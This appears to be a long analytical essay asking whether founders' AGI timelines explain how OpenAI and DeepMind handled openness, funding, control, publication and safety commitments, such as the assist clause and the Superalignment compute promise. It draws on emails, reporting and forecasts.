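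He took seriously the critic's scenario, in which AI improves very suddenly and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. In that case, if OpenAI had published everything, an unscrupulous person with enough hardware could build the unsafe one. He therefore thought it would make sense "to start being less open" as AI came closer. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science, although sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup".

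The email does not prove that the openness was a pose, because within three months of it OpenAI was prepared to tell a journalist that it might become more secretive. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at the magazine *Wired*, and Musk approved it. Brockman wrote that giving away research was best in the short term but might not be later, for example if a technology was potentially dangerous. He did not mention recruitment. A small lab that wanted to hire researchers from Google had to let them publish, so commercial motives explain OpenAI's openness in 2016 better than they explain its planned secrecy.

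Two years later, competition had become a reason for secrecy too. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company, Tesla, wrote to Musk that OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google on its current funding. He added that continuing to publish might be making things worse, because Google could easily copy any advance and use it at a larger scale. Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman. Two months later Altman circulated a draft of the charter, with a warning that OpenAI expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing. Neither the draft nor the published charter gives competition as a reason. Sutskever had made the safety argument in 2016, so it was not an excuse invented afterwards. But by 2018 safety and competition were both reasons to publish less, so we can't tell from OpenAI's later secrecy which mattered more.

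GPT-2 was the first prominent case. OpenAI announced the model, which could write fluent paragraphs, in February 2019, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Publicity explains the decision better than commercial secrecy does. Withholding the model produced headlines about an AI too dangerous to release and cost very little, as OpenAI had no product to sell. A company guarding a trade secret would be unlikely to give it away after nine months.

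A short AGI timeline doesn't explain GPT-2's staged release well either. OpenAI feared that people might misuse a model that already existed, and someone who expected AGI in 2100 could have shared that fear. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) now calls the worry misplaced, but credits it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successively stronger models so that society can adapt to each one. This practice also makes commercial sense for a software company. From GPT-3 in 2020 onwards, OpenAI sold access to its main models without releasing the models themselves. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size and training methods, citing both competition and safety. OpenAI had become less open, as Sutskever had planned, but a company with no opinion about AGI would probably have done the same.

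### Who would control the money

In 2016 OpenAI could still get most of its computing power at a steep discount. GeekWire, citing court filings, reports that Amazon was providing $50 million of computing for $10 million. Microsoft then offered $60 million of computing for the same price, on the condition that OpenAI promote its products. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the condition.

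This stopped being enough in 2017. In June, Sutskever estimated that a lab now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to stay competitive. His immediate request was only to go from 600 chips to 5,000, for at most $12 million plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs. In November, Brockman estimated that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018, and wrote that more money wouldn't make it move faster. But the founders also thought they would eventually have to raise $10 billion. If spending had tripled every year from $150 million in 2018, the total would have passed $10 billion in 2022, just before the earliest date in Sutskever's forecast.

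Donations fell far short of that. According to OpenAI figures reported in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), Musk gave the non-profit less than $45 million, while all its other donors together gave more than $90 million. OpenAI writes in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024) that it realised in early 2017 that AGI would cost billions, and that it and Musk agreed that summer to create a for-profit company. Musk then asked for a majority of the shares, initial control and to be chief executive. He promised that his control would quickly be diluted as the board grew to between 12 and 16 people.

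Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted. According to notes that Zilis sent to Musk in August, their only non-negotiable demand was that no single person should have absolute control of AGI. But in the September email they admitted that they had been making decisions based on the prospect of a financial return in two or three years, and that they hadn't pressed the question of control because they thought their shares were good enough. They also wrote that Musk could become a dictator if he chose to and that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying with the non-profit.

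In this case, belief in AGI explains the founders' conduct better than money does. By their own account, money was a reason to sign. Objecting to Musk's control put most of their funding at risk, and Musk told them that he had supplied 70% of the cash so far. The objection would also have mattered much less if OpenAI was going to be an ordinary software company. The evidence isn't perfect, since plenty of founders would refuse to work under an owner with total control whatever they were building. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Musk Wanted Control of OpenAI* (2026) reports that Altman gave a similar account at the trial, saying that Musk's demand had made him "extremely uncomfortable". But he was a defendant by then, so the 2017 email is stronger evidence.

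Brockman applied the same kind of test to Musk. In November 2017 he wrote in his journal that Musk was "of course" not going to risk his personal money or give up on Mars. If Musk really thought AGI would come first and change everything, Brockman asked, "then why not?" According to OpenAI, Musk had said he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. He had also told Brockman in 2015 to announce $1 billion of funding for OpenAI, and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. Other donors gave a little over $90 million, which left about $910 million for Musk to cover. He gave $45 million, about 5% of that.

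Musk's refusal to fund OpenAI is better evidence of his view of OpenAI, and of his wish for control, than of his timeline. He may still have believed in AGI, but he thought OpenAI had almost no chance against Google. In December 2018 he put the probability that OpenAI would be relevant without a dramatic change at 0%, and wrote that it would need billions of dollars a year immediately "or forget it". Even someone certain that AGI is coming has no reason to fund a lab he expects to lose. Musk preferred to build AGI at Tesla, and in 2023 he started his own AI company, xAI.

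### The capped-profit company

For a few weeks in January 2018, OpenAI considered raising money by selling a digital currency, but its safety staff had concerns and Musk opposed the idea. After Musk left, Altman looked for a way to take investors' money without giving them unlimited profits. By March he was planning to cap their returns at 50 times their investment. When OpenAI LP opened a year later, the cap for the first investors was 100 times.

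The non-profit's board controlled the new company, and any profit above the cap belonged to the non-profit. Investors and employees had to sign an agreement that the company's duty to the charter came before their own returns. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Altman told Musk that investors had agreed on the clear understanding that "they should never expect a profit".

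The cap cost people only what they expected to earn above it. An investor who saw no chance of a return above 100 times gave up nothing by accepting it, while one who saw a 5% chance of a 1,000-fold return gave up 900 × 5%, or 45 times the original stake, in expected value. Founders who secretly doubted AGI could therefore have offered the cap for publicity, expecting to lose nothing by it. The cap is evidence, at most, that they had thought about what should happen to extreme profits.

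OpenAI's plan not to sell products is better evidence. In the draft announcement, Altman wrote that the company could create the most value by "exclusively" developing new technology and not selling commercial products. It hoped to work out how to make money only after it had built safe AGI, though it was open to some licensing before then. An ordinary start-up would not usually tell investors this. OpenAI still held this position when it made its first big deal with Microsoft in July 2019. In a statement that month, quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI admitted that a product was the most obvious way to cover costs but said that building one would mean changing its focus. It planned to license its technology to Microsoft instead, but within a year it was selling access to GPT-3.

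Altman testified in 2026 that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The record supports the part about money. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever hoped that a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, but nobody expected donors to give billions. Whether OpenAI needed billions depended on its other goal of staying at the front. The founders could have done safety research on a smaller budget, but they ruled this out in the charter on the grounds that OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge" of AI to have any influence over AGI. That argument may be right, but any ambitious technology company would want to be at the cutting edge anyway.

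OpenAI removed the profit cap when it completed another restructuring in October 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group critical of the change, reports that the non-profit received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, in place of its claim on all profits above the cap. The non-profit will also get more shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The group worries that this gives the people in charge of safety a reason to prefer speed. The incentive is strongest for those who expect AGI within a few years, since a tenfold rise could look quite achievable to them.

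### The promise to stop competing

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI feared that a race in the last stage of AGI development would leave no time for adequate safety precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

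In terms of the racing model above, OpenAI was claiming to value a careful rival's win almost as much as its own. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Brockman as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". In January 2018, while urging Musk to back a huge expansion, he also wrote privately that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies, and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. But he put this under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called the company's biggest tool. He seems to have believed in restraint and also seen that it was good for the company's reputation.

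The promise to help a rival committed OpenAI to little in 2018, because OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival was "value-aligned". The obvious candidate was DeepMind, which was ahead and had its own safety researchers. But Musk thought a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news", and seven months before the charter, Sutskever and Brockman had told him they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an AGI dictatorship. OpenAI's founders could easily have decided that DeepMind was not value-aligned.

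Within 15 months the promise conflicted with OpenAI's fundraising. During the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft, Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to preserve the assist clause, and Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that allowed Microsoft to block OpenAI from any merger. He confronted Altman, who denied that it existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes this account from a 2026 investigation by *The New Yorker*, and Tech Brew summarises the same reporting, which relied partly on Amodei's notes. Amodei later left to co-found Anthropic and now competes with Altman, but his claim about the provision is specific enough to check against a copy of the contract.

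In the draft announcement of the capped-profit company three months earlier, Altman had written that OpenAI was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if investors got nothing. If Amodei's account is accurate, OpenAI gave a partner the power to block such a merger as soon as a large investment depended on doing so. Even with that veto in place, OpenAI could have paused its own work or lent researchers to a rival, but a merger would have been the fullest form of assistance.

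### Has anything triggered the clause?

Forecasts have since fallen within the two-year window, including Amodei's for as early as 2026 and Anthropic's for early 2027. Anthropic calls itself safety-focused and is run by Amodei, who fought for the clause. Yet OpenAI does not seem to have invoked the promise or said publicly that any rival has met its conditions.

OpenAI can defend this on the clause's wording. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that some lab will build AGI within two years, and that four labs, including itself, are equally likely to be first. Each rival then has only a 20% chance of getting there first in that time, far short of "better than even". Even if AGI were certain to arrive, each would have only a 25% chance. On this reading, a short timeline triggers the clause only when one rival is clearly ahead, so the clause would not apply in a close race, where the founders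 expected safety to suffer most.

The phrase could also mean that a rival will probably succeed within two years, whether or not it comes first. Several labs might then qualify at once, and the charter has no rule for choosing between them. OpenAI would make these judgements itself, with a great deal of money at stake, and nobody outside the company can declare that the trigger has been met. The charter also gives this condition only as an example of what a "typical" agreement might contain, so OpenAI could set a different threshold.

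People outside the company have nonetheless argued over the promise. OpenAI's 2023 statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, cited the promise and the profit cap as ways it had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI's December 2024 restructuring proposal did not mention the promise. Not For Private Gain reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the new company adopt the whole charter before they agreed not to object, and that a lawyer in the Delaware office described this as one of their key concessions. But the group points out that the promise would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and it is not there.

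Altman published a new set of principles on 26 April 2026 without the clause, but the charter on OpenAI's website still contained it in June. Euronews (2026) therefore went a little too far in reporting that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. Altman wrote that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its principles change, but he did not explain the omission or mention the charter.

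He did write that OpenAI expects periods in which it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader than the old promise in one way, since it could apply even when OpenAI is in the lead. It is also much weaker, because it gives no example of a trigger and would not require OpenAI to give up its own project. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a deal to test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Such a deal would fit the new principles, but it would be a much smaller step than one lab closing its programme to help the other.

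OpenAI has also changed how it talks about competition. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business* notes that Altman's April post described decentralised power as wide access to AI, not as a choice of many providers. By 30 November, he and Brockman had written in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition drives progress and helps to prevent a concentration of power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want labs to agree on limits to how far AI surpasses people, with safeguards before each step up. Every lab could keep competing up to the limit under such an agreement, whereas in 2018 OpenAI had promised to stop competing if a careful rival got close enough to AGI.

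## DeepMind: a steady forecast and changing conduct

OpenAI's founders changed their minds about AGI while they were also changing their plans, so it is hard to tell whether one caused the other. DeepMind allows a cleaner comparison because Shane Legg, who founded the lab in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, has given roughly the same date for AGI since before the company existed. DeepMind first tried to keep AGI out of Google's sole control and published most of its research. Later it merged with another Google lab and began holding papers back. If Legg's date stayed the same throughout, something else probably caused these changes. The comparison is imperfect because Hassabis, not Legg, ran the company, and Google owned it from 2014.

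### Legg's date and Hassabis's

| When | Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Legg | Roughly human-level AGI | Most likely year 2025, mean 2028, 90% range 2018–2036 |
| 2011 | Legg | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| May 2023 | Hassabis | AGI | A few years away, maybe a decade |
| 2023 | Legg | AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can | Still 50% by 2028 |
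| 2025 | Hassabis | Human-level AI | Three to five years away |
| Late 2025 | Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 50% by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later |
| August 2026 | Hassabis | AGI | "Close at hand" |

Legg told TIME in 2023 that he had first settled on 2028 more than two decades earlier, as a software engineer, after reading a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) expressed his forecast as a probability distribution. He still gave a date of around 2028 in an October 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

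Legg's forecast is less constant than it looks. His 2011 figures gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018 and a 50% chance by 2028. Once 2018 had passed without AGI, they implied a 44% chance of it arriving by 2028, or (50 − 10) / (100 − 10). If the probability rose evenly between those two years, that chance had fallen to 19% by the end of 2025, but Legg still said 50%. He may have become more confident because AI was improving quickly, or he may have been forecasting an easier milestone. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains that minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, which could also do things like develop new scientific theories, would follow between 2031 and 2034. Either way, Legg doesn't seem to have changed his mind suddenly around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022,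 the period that matters most here.

Hassabis's forecasts are vaguer than Legg's. Fortune reported in 2025 that he expected AI to rival humans in five years, which is at the late end of the range in the table. All his statements are compatible with a date near 2030, but "a few years, maybe a decade" is so wide that he could have changed his mind a lot without contradicting it. He also hopes that forecasts will move governments to act, which gives him a reason to sound urgent. If ChatGPT convinced Hassabis that AGI was much closer, we could learn little from Legg's steady forecast about why the company changed.

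Legg's forecast is unlikely to be advertising. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promises of AGI keep attracting money because they are too far off for anyone to check. Legg named a year long before he had a company to promote, and that year is now close. According to TIME, he took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university. He changed careers and began a PhD in Switzerland in 2003, when most AI researchers would have dismissed such a date.

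Legg also thought AGI would be dangerous. He closed his talk at a London meeting on Halloween 2009 with a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s, which Wood (2009) described soon afterwards in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*. In 2011 he called AI the biggest risk of the century. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at 5% to 50%, and added that nobody had a good estimate. By 2023 he led DeepMind's technical work on AGI safety and told TIME there was a 70% chance that researchers would solve alignment by 2028. If the chance of solving alignment by then is independent of when AGI arrives, he was accepting about a 15% chance (0.5 × 0.3) that AGI would come by 2028 with alignment unsolved.

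### Conditions on the sale to Google

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the founders secured a promise that nobody would use their technology for military purposes, and an ethics board to oversee its use. Someone who expected AGI around 2028 had good reason to ask for these terms, since whoever owned the lab by then might own AGI too. The founders of an ordinary software company would have had much less reason to bargain for them.

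The conditions are better evidence of what the founders believed than of what Google did. Google gave up little by agreeing to them. DeepMind would not say who sat on the ethics board, so outsiders could not hold its members to account, and the board did little to constrain Google.

The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that they had proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those non-profit groups use. According to The Verge Today, they thought a single company shouldn't control AI as powerful as the kind they were working on. OpenAI's founders had a similar worry, but about Hassabis. Google called off the talks in April 2021, and an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

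Founders who sell a company often want their freedom back, whatever they think about AGI. A partial spin-out would fit that motive well, since it might also have made DeepMind's founders richer. A non-profit structure fits it much less well because it would have limited their earnings, though they may not have minded much, since they had already been paid for the company in 2014. Still, their demand for shared control makes most sense if they thought they were building something far more powerful than a product.

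Google had commercial reasons to refuse, since it was covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted to earn money from the lab's research. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), which covers an interview with the author of a new book on Hassabis, reports that Hassabis secretly built a hedge fund inside DeepMind. He may have wanted trading income to make the lab less dependent on Google, but a wish to beat Jim Simons, the best-known mathematical investor, may explain the fund just as well.

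After Google refused, Hassabis and Legg stayed. They could have resigned and started a new lab, as Dario Amodei and his colleagues did when they left OpenAI to found Anthropic, but they would have lost Google's computing power and probably several years of progress. If they thought AGI was about seven years away, they may have expected to have more influence from inside. But people who just liked their jobs would have stayed too, so the founders' demands are better evidence of their beliefs than their decision to stay.

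The military condition did not last either. In 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon contract, Google publicly pledged not to build AI for weapons, but it removed the pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter against the deal, and in May a group of London staff began campaigning for a union. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals, so Google could expect to lose government business to rivals if it refused, whereas no such business was at stake when it accepted the condition in 2014.

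### Open research, then a merger

DeepMind published heavily throughout the years its founders tried to limit Google's control. Its best-known scientific contribution is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. More than two million researchers in 190 countries have used it, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind released AlphaFold's code and a free database of predictions in July 2021, three months after the independence talks ended, so their end did not make the lab secretive.

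Legg's beliefs don't easily explain this openness. In 2011 he had warned that large companies or governments might secretly panic about AI and start an arms race. Anyone with that fear and a forecast of AGI around 2028 had some reason to keep the most useful methods private from the start. Recruitment explains the publishing better, as it did at OpenAI. Publishing research on language models also cost Google little while nobody was making much money from them.

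ChatGPT changed that. Fearing for its search business, Google declared a "code red" in late 2022. In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Announcing the merger in *Google DeepMind*, Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised to "significantly accelerate" progress and to build general AI more safely. They also presented the research as a source of Google's next products. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams*, described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind.

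Hassabis had his own reasons to agree to the merger, which put him in charge of Google's most capable AI systems and gave him far more computing power. Someone who expected AGI soon and trusted himself with it might gladly have given up his remaining independence for that. But this motive had existed for years, and the merger came only after a rival's product threatened Google's main business.

According to TBPN Digest, Hassabis saw ChatGPT's release as war. He organised the merged lab into "strike teams", a method he had learned in the video game industry, and moved researchers onto shared code with defined goals. Within two and a half years, Gemini had overtaken OpenAI's models on benchmarks. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* also reports that the lab now releases products much more often.

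### The publication rules of 2025

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Its evidence came from seven current and former scientists at the lab, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to the part of the report reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind now held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before release, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other language models, in 2017.

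Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing research and that the new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish, but it did not deny the embargo. The *Financial Times* relied on anonymous sources, including former employees who may have resented the company, but its report gives a specific length for the embargo, which makes the central claim fairly credible.

The papers DeepMind reportedly held back are better evidence of its motive than the embargo is. Sherwood News reports that they included findings that Google's models performed worse than others and that OpenAI's models had weaknesses. Hiding a poor test result helps a company that sells AI, but does nothing to stop a terrorist or a careless lab from building dangerous AI. Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) likewise describes a shift from open research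 to commercialisation.

The policy also weakened one of the lab's main attractions for researchers, the freedom to publish. Fortune (2026) reports that, of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind over the previous 12 months, a quarter went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The figures come from Zeki, a company that tracks technical talent. Zeki links DeepMind's worsening hiring and retention to the new rules. That can be only part of the explanation, since OpenAI also offers researchers little freedom to publish. DeepMind engineers told Nolan that colleagues were also leaving for large pay offers, for shares in companies about to go public, and out of frustration at being behind.

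### Whether the approach of 2028 explains the secrecy

The time left shrinks even if a forecast stays the same. In January 2014 Legg's date for AGI was 14 years away, and a six-month embargo would have covered less than 4% of the time remaining. By 2025 the date was about three years away, and the same embargo covered around 17%. A six-month lead is worth much more when AGI is close than when it is far off. DeepMind may always have intended to become more secretive as AGI approached, as Ilya Sutskever proposed for OpenAI in 2016.

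There is some evidence for this. In January 2023 Hassabis told TIME that the lab might soon have to publish less, and complained about "freeloaders", including some countries, that read other people's research without contributing any. He said this more than two years before reports of the embargo, but also six weeks after ChatGPT came out, when Google already had commercial reasons to say the same thing.

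The timing and content of the changes both suggest that competition mattered more. Legg's date was only five months closer at the merger than at ChatGPT's release, which can't explain such a sudden reorganisation. DeepMind also wouldn't need to suppress embarrassing comparisons to protect the world from dangerous methods, or even to win a race to AGI.

Legg's steady forecast makes a change in his own timeline an unlikely cause of DeepMind's changed conduct. Belief in AGI may still have had an effect, because a fixed belief can affect how people react to something new. A lab that expects AGI in 2028 may feel more pressure to catch up with a rival quickly than one that expects it in 2060. ChatGPT threatened search, so Google's leaders would probably have responded to it whatever they believed about AGI. But some people at DeepMind may have worked harder on that response because they thought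 AGI was at stake.

Legg's forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 also doesn't represent everyone at the company. In 2023 his internal AGI discussion group had about 600 members, or a quarter of DeepMind's staff, though some of the others surely expected AGI soon too. Google made the decision to refuse DeepMind independence in 2021, and the Pentagon contract was also Google's. Nobody has published Pichai's timeline for those years in as much detail as Legg's.

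### Hassabis steps back in 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He explained the move partly by his timeline. In a note to staff, published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), he wrote that AGI felt close at hand and that he wanted the "time and space to focus on the big picture". Pichai wrote that Hassabis would focus fully on shaping the future of AGI.

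The company's recent trouble offers another explanation. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, and *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) notes that several leading researchers had left. One engineer told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time, and that it usually reorganises when something is underperforming. Another engineer described working 60-hour weeks to catch up and could not recall seeing Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office. Google says that he is often in the London office and that the new role is an expansion.

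Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the models that might become AGI, which a believer in near-term AGI should value highly. This could be reasonable if he thinks the outcome now depends more on governments and agreements between labs than on how anyone trains Gemini, or if he had already lost much of that control. His plans for the free time are mixed evidence. He wants to advise on AGI strategy, but also to spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. He says AI should prove its value by helping to cure diseases. He had that ambition long before AGI seemed close, and if AGI is close, it may soon do much of Isomorphic's work anyway.

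His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has been at DeepMind for 13 years but did not inherit the title of chief executive. He reports directly to Pichai and works in California. In *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026), several engineers said they feared the barrier between the lab and its parent was breaking down. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. Still, Google's formal control is about as direct as the founders had feared, while one of them says AGI is near.

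Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left on the same day to start a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose goes beyond profit. He told the *New York Times* that working outside a public company would let his team make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. DeepMind's founders had made a similar case for independence. Dean's company will still depend partly on Alphabet, which is investing in it and supplying its computing power.

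## OpenAI's four-year plan to align superintelligence, 2023 and 2024

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI set a deadline for a piece of safety work, which neither its charter nor Shane Legg's forecast had done. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, wrote that superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive this decade, and that it might lead to human extinction. They admitted that OpenAI had no way to control such a system. They would lead a new team that would try to solve the core technical problems within four years, and OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date".

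"Could arrive this decade" is a weak forecast, since it fits even a 10% chance. But a 10% chance of something that might kill everyone is enough reason to start work at once, and the deadline of July 2027 left only two and a half years before the decade ended. Sutskever and Leike also explained that OpenAI's ordinary safety work would not be enough, because companies train their models partly on people's judgements of the answers, and people can't reliably judge the work of something much smarter than they are.

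The team planned to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher, then use huge amounts of compute to have it do the rest of the alignment work. AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems, and automated searches would look for bad behaviour and its causes inside a model. The team would also deliberately train some misaligned models to check that its methods caught them. It would count its work as a solution only if it convinced other machine learning and safety researchers. The compute promise was central to the plan because all of this needed a lot of chips.

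### What the 20% meant

OpenAI worded the promise in two ways. At the start of the announcement, it introduced the team and then promised the compute to "this effort". Further down, it promised the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said it expected many teams to contribute. Under the second wording, OpenAI could count compute used for relevant work anywhere in the company.

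"Secured to date" seems to mean the chips that OpenAI already had or had contracted for in July 2023, which would exclude later purchases. How the 20% would be spread over the four years was even less clear. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a person familiar with the team who said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the figure. The promise might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the compute in the fourth.

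The differences are large. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and tripled its supply every year, it would have a total of 4,000 units over four years. This growth rate is invented. The top row shows the most generous reading, which the words "to date" appear to rule out.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
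| 20% of everything, including later purchases | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 1% of the 2023 amount for three years, then 17% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 0.5% |

On the second reading, OpenAI would have given up a fifth of its chips in the first year, when it had too few. Leike seems to have had something like this in mind when he wrote on Twitter that 20% "is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). On the last reading, OpenAI would have given up almost nothing for three years, and then less than 1% of what it had by then. A company that expected superintelligence within the decade presumably also expected to buy many more chips, so it had reason to know that a promise based on its 2023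 supply would soon cover only a small share of them.

In CSET's terms, OpenAI had "tied its hands" by making a public commitment, but without a definition of that commitment, outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had broken it. The team's own researchers were best placed to notice a breach.

### What the team received

The team had about 25 people by the end. In December 2023 it published its main result, from an experiment on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. The weak model stood in for humans and the strong one for a superintelligence. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 often did better than the weaker model, though usually not as well as when it learned from correct answers. This was useful work on one part of the plan, but it was still far from an automated alignment researcher. One of Kahn's sources said a lack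 of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. Its compute came out of the company's normal budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budget meetings, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

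The sources were anonymous, and people close to a team that has lost a budget fight are likely to blame management. Most research teams also want more chips than they get. But the sources agreed on a fact about the amount of compute, which is less easily explained by resentment, and OpenAI did not respond when Kahn asked for comment. Some sources also feared that talking would cause them to lose their jobs or shares. Leike's public complaint was milder. He wrote that his team had "sometimes" struggled for compute over the previous few months, and did not accuse OpenAI of breaking the 20% promise.

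The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever had voted to fire him and never returned to work at OpenAI, which left the team without the only leader with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. Both accounts could be true if the team never had much compute and had a harder time getting it without Sutskever.

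### The resignations and OpenAI's reply

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May 2024. Sutskever did not criticise the company in public. But Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, a summary of an article in *The Atlantic*, reports that before Altman was fired, Sutskever privately told three board members that Altman shouldn't be the person with his finger on the button for AGI.

Leike gave his reasons in a series of posts, quoted at length in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, a running account on the forum LessWrong. He had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. He thought that it should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including on security, monitoring and alignment, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint was that the company did not act as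 though it believed its own forecast. He still expected AGI himself, and at the end of the thread he told OpenAI's employees to "feel the AGI" and to act with suitable gravity, as Goldman (2024) reports.

Just over ten months into the four-year plan, OpenAI told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep up with "the stakes of each new model". They wanted to put much more weight on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. They did not say how much compute the team had received.

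Their position is reasonable in itself. Many researchers think the best way to learn about alignment is to study the most capable existing models, and the team had planned to do some of that too. But in the 2023 announcement, OpenAI had described Superalignment as an addition to its work on the safety of current models. By that definition, OpenAI had to do more testing of each new product anyway, and that testing could not replace the work it was closing down.

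### Later safety teams

OpenAI made bolder public forecasts after this, and in January 2025 Altman wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Several of its other long-term safety teams closed or lost their independence, but they should have grown if shorter timelines had made OpenAI more willing to fund their work.

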